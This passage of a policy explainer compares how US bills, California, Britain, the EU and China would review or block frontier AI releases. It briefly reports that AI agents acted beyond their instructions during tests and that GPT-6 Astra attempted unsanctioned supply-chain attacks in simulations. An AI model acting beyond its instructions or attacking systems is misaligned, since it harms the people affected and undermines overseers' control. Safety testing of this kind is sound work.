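Private verifiers may be too lenient with the developers who hire them. FRONTIER would address this through licensing, so a verifier that did poor work could lose its right to operate. But somebody has to supervise the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, lists the jobs the July bill gave to its new office, which include licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. An office with too few people could become a bottleneck itself.

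Government testing has the same problem in a more direct form. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that a proposed requirement for CAISI testing would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up with every release. Still, it thought that with roughly five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a private assessment industry that doesn't exist yet.

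That seems right for now. One well-funded office could handle five companies, and CAISI already does this kind of work. But CAISI is small, and SAFE's evaluators would have to work inside several companies all year, so Congress would need to fund a much larger staff before the 18 months end.

### GPT-5.6 under two of the bills

If MONITOR had been in force in June, OpenAI could not have put GPT-5.6 on sale without approval. It might have needed approval even for the preview, depending on whether giving a model to 20 customers counts as a release. Independent verifiers would have tested the model, as companies such as Irregular were already doing for OpenAI.

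Under a licensing system, OpenAI would have known which office to apply to and could have asked a court to review a refusal. But if the regulator had delayed its decision, OpenAI would have been worse off than it was under voluntary review, because it could not lawfully have launched while it waited. Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to sign off before even the limited launch, and a licensing office inside his department could have enforced that by withholding a decision until they all agreed. Courts can order an agency to act on a delayed application, but seldom within 13 days. De Mooy's deadline is therefore much more necessary for a licence than for a voluntary review.

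If SAFE had been fully in force, government evaluators would have tested GPT-5.6 before most of OpenAI's own staff used it. Officials would have learned about its hacking skills earlier, leaving them less to find out in the last week of June. If the models had met the federal standards, OpenAI could have released all three to everyone on 26 June. If Sol had failed, the Commerce Secretary could have kept it even from the first 20 customers. Luna might well have passed separately, since it was worse at hacking than a model OpenAI already sold.

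But the 18-month wait changes the answer. If Congress had passed SAFE on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order, most of it would not have taken effect until December 2027. In June 2026 the government would have had only the emergency power. GPT-5.6 never completed a working attack on well-defended software in OpenAI's tests, so Lutnick would have struggled to call it a serious and immediate danger. Officials would probably still have relied on a request, as they did.

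Hashim and colleagues describe both bills as having officials judge the model. They don't mention officials reviewing a list of customers, which was the part of the June request that OpenAI's rivals and would-be users found hardest to predict. A regulator could still require such lists as a condition of approval unless Congress ruled them out.

### Can any of them pass?

Any of these bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

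The next Congress looks more favourable to setting rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

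That makes SAFE's one Republican sponsor more important than a single sponsor might seem. MONITOR has no Republican sponsors. FRONTIER had several Republican supporters in July, but Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version. Trahan says they are still talking.

The treatment of state laws may explain his absence. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and Obernolte promoted the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Uniform rules are also a large part of what companies want from Congress. But members of both parties opposed the idea. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do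 more harm than good because of the state laws it would override. Trahan dropped the provision blocking state laws, which has probably gained her Democratic votes and given Republicans less reason to join her.

A Senate draft by John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, negotiators were still far from a deal, and Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule in January.

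Democrats have not agreed among themselves either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, has published her own six principles for an AI law. In November, Hashim and colleagues thought FRONTIER and SAFE each "might have a shot", but called the outlook grim if Congress had only a few months to act. SAFE looks more likely to attract Republicans, and FRONTIER would be easier for companies to accept. A mix of the two may have a better chance than either alone.

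### What California requires

California enacted a frontier model law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

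The state can seek fines of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks these rules, but no official can use SB 53 to block a release. A company that published an honest account of a dangerous model and followed its own framework could lawfully release the model the same day. The law would not have changed GPT-5.6's launch date, because OpenAI published a safety report with the preview.

On 18 November, California released a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown if a catastrophe is imminent, and to cap the automation of AI research. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has said he will work with the legislature to carry out the recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so if the legislature acts before Congress, California may be the first American government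 with clear legal power to stop a frontier model domestically.

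## How do other governments handle releases?

Britain, the European Union and China have each built a system for checking advanced models. British officials often test a model before its public release, but cannot block it. Developers don't need EU approval to release a model, but the EU can force them to withdraw it. China requires approval before a chatbot opens to the public, mainly to control what it tells people.

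### Britain tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, which found the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, gets models early under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters (Sandle, 2026) that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the United States had anything similar. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan said the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025.

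In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do, including delaying or banning release, if the institute found that a model might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In his reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that Britain prefers to regulate AI where people use it. He mentioned a procurement law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and existing laws against chemical and biological incidents. He did not name any power to delay or ban a model's release.

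Narayan has since become more open to legislation. He told Sandle that Britain would consider regulating if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, and in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the changes he was planning that month to a cybersecurity bill covered how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, and would not have given anyone control over releases.

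### The American request to go first

Britain's reliance on goodwill became a problem in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

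A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not previously excluded the British, who had tested GPT-5.6 before its general release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

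Kelly's article appeared on 9 September, two weeks before anyone reported the request. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add foreign partners quickly. Anthropic declined to discuss the request with Politico, but its public statement suggests it was following the government's wishes.

OpenAI's response is harder to establish. It declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 28 September the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports tests it ran before the model's public release. These tests do not show whether OpenAI resisted the request, because US agencies may already have finished with the model, or OpenAI may have shared it before officials asked.

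The American reason has some force, since people who defend government networks benefit from seeing a new model early. But the head start is meant to keep out attackers, not British testers, who can also help the developer, as they did with GPT-5.6. If they have to wait for a US review to finish, the developer has less time before launch to fix the problems they find.

Each extra tester adds some risk. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that the institute was among several organisations whose AI agents had acted beyond their instructions during tests that summer. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its test. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents, so this is a reason for every tester to have better security. The US official did not offer it as a reason for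 going first.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request after lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the newspaper's account that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), also relied on the Telegraph. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had replied to Reuters.

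Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the gap for Anthropic's models was at least 32 days.

Cooperation appears to have continued since. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't switch these off, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access, though it may have done so only after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

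Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need a new law to compel access. They suggest that the institute also do work that depends less on developers' goodwill, such as helping private British testing firms meet a common standard. A law might not have solved the September problem. Britain could make early testing a condition of selling a model there, but a developer could launch in Britain late or not at all. If the Commerce Department imposed another order like the one in June, Anthropic would need an American licence to give the model to British officials. It could then obey both governments only by staying out of the British market.

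### The EU can recall a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting order. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

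A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. They can argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission may reject the argument.

The developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
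- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its computers against theft and intrusion.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a code of practice that spells out these duties, which companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories must examine the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also send a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day they put a model on the market. If they send an interim report by then, they may send the full one up to 15 working days later. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

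A developer can notify the Commission, send its report and launch the same day, without waiting for an answer.

The Commission's strongest powers apply when something seems wrong. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts and requiring access through an API or to the source code. It can then "request" that the developer fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

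Unlike the request made for GPT-5.6, a request from the Commission is what Americans would call an order. A company that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The developer has procedural rights and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or reduce it.

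Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but the proposal did not cover these powers. They have now been in force for four months. Gathering documents, evaluating a model and hearing the developer's side would probably take most of that time, so it is too early to judge how willing the Commission is to use them.

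The EU's AI Act exempts developers of most open models from some paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to take such a model's weights off its website, but copies already downloaded would remain in use.

### What Europeans lost in June

Europeans and Americans both lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days after the June order. When Commerce let selected US institutions use Mythos 5 again, their European employees could use it too, but institutions in Europe still had no access.

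The AI Act gave European officials no remedy, and it still doesn't. It governs models sold in the EU, and the Commission can take them off the market, but nothing in the Act requires a company to keep selling a model or lets the Commission make a company restore one. A European business that wants protection against another such order has to arrange it itself, for instance by keeping a second supplier.

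### China approves services before they open

China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this requirement as covering most public chatbots. In practice, filing means submitting test results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and waiting for national approval before launching the service.

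TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the provider must test. It lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

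In a separate test, the provider draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse 95 per cent of them. To stop a model from passing by refusing everything, the document also requires it to refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

These tests would not have caught what worried American officials about Mythos. A model could be excellent at breaking into computers and still pass, as long as it gave acceptable answers to the test questions.

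The wait for approval in China is usually longer than OpenAI's. Chinese law firms tend to advise clients to allow several months. The first few services got through faster, and Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the regulator had approved 302 services. A company that builds its product on an approved model can often use a simpler registration process.

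The 2023 measures apply only to organisations that offer AI to the public in China. Anyone who builds a chatbot for the Chinese public on published model weights must get approval for the chatbot. A developer that runs no public service in China can publish the weights themselves without going through the assessment, so China does not check models that foreigners download. The American framework also does not regulate open models after release.

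On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed tighter export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

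Unlike the Commerce Department's June order, Beijing's draft would not restrict remote access. It would instead control the transfer of the model itself.

### How American practice compares

| | When officials see a model | Can they stop a release? | Main purpose | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, if the developer agrees | They can restrict foreign access, on disputed legal grounds; they have no clear power over sales to Americans | National security, mainly against hacking | The executive order, but not the framework or most test results |
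| Britain | Before release, if the developer agrees | No | To understand and reduce serious risks | Many of the institute's results |
| European Union | A report by launch day; access to the model if the Commission demands it | They can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Health, safety, security and fundamental rights | The law and the code; most safety reports are confidential |
| China | Before a public service opens | Yes, for public services in China | Mainly control of content | The rules and lists of approved services, but not most test results |

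The EU's system has the clearest legal basis, but it is poorly suited to giving defenders a head start. Hackers could have been using a model for months by the time the Commission had evaluated it and asked for its withdrawal. The American and British reviews come early enough to help, but both depend on the developer's consent, and British officials have much less leverage than American ones.

Britain is more open than the United States about test results, though not about tests still under way. When a member of Parliament asked which developers had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. But the institute publicly reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. CAISI has not published a comparable account of its findings on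 GPT-5.6.

The rules in Britain, the EU and China also have no provision for officials to review a developer's customers one at a time. A Chinese provider may wait months for approval, but it can then open its service to the whole country without showing officials a customer list like OpenAI's.
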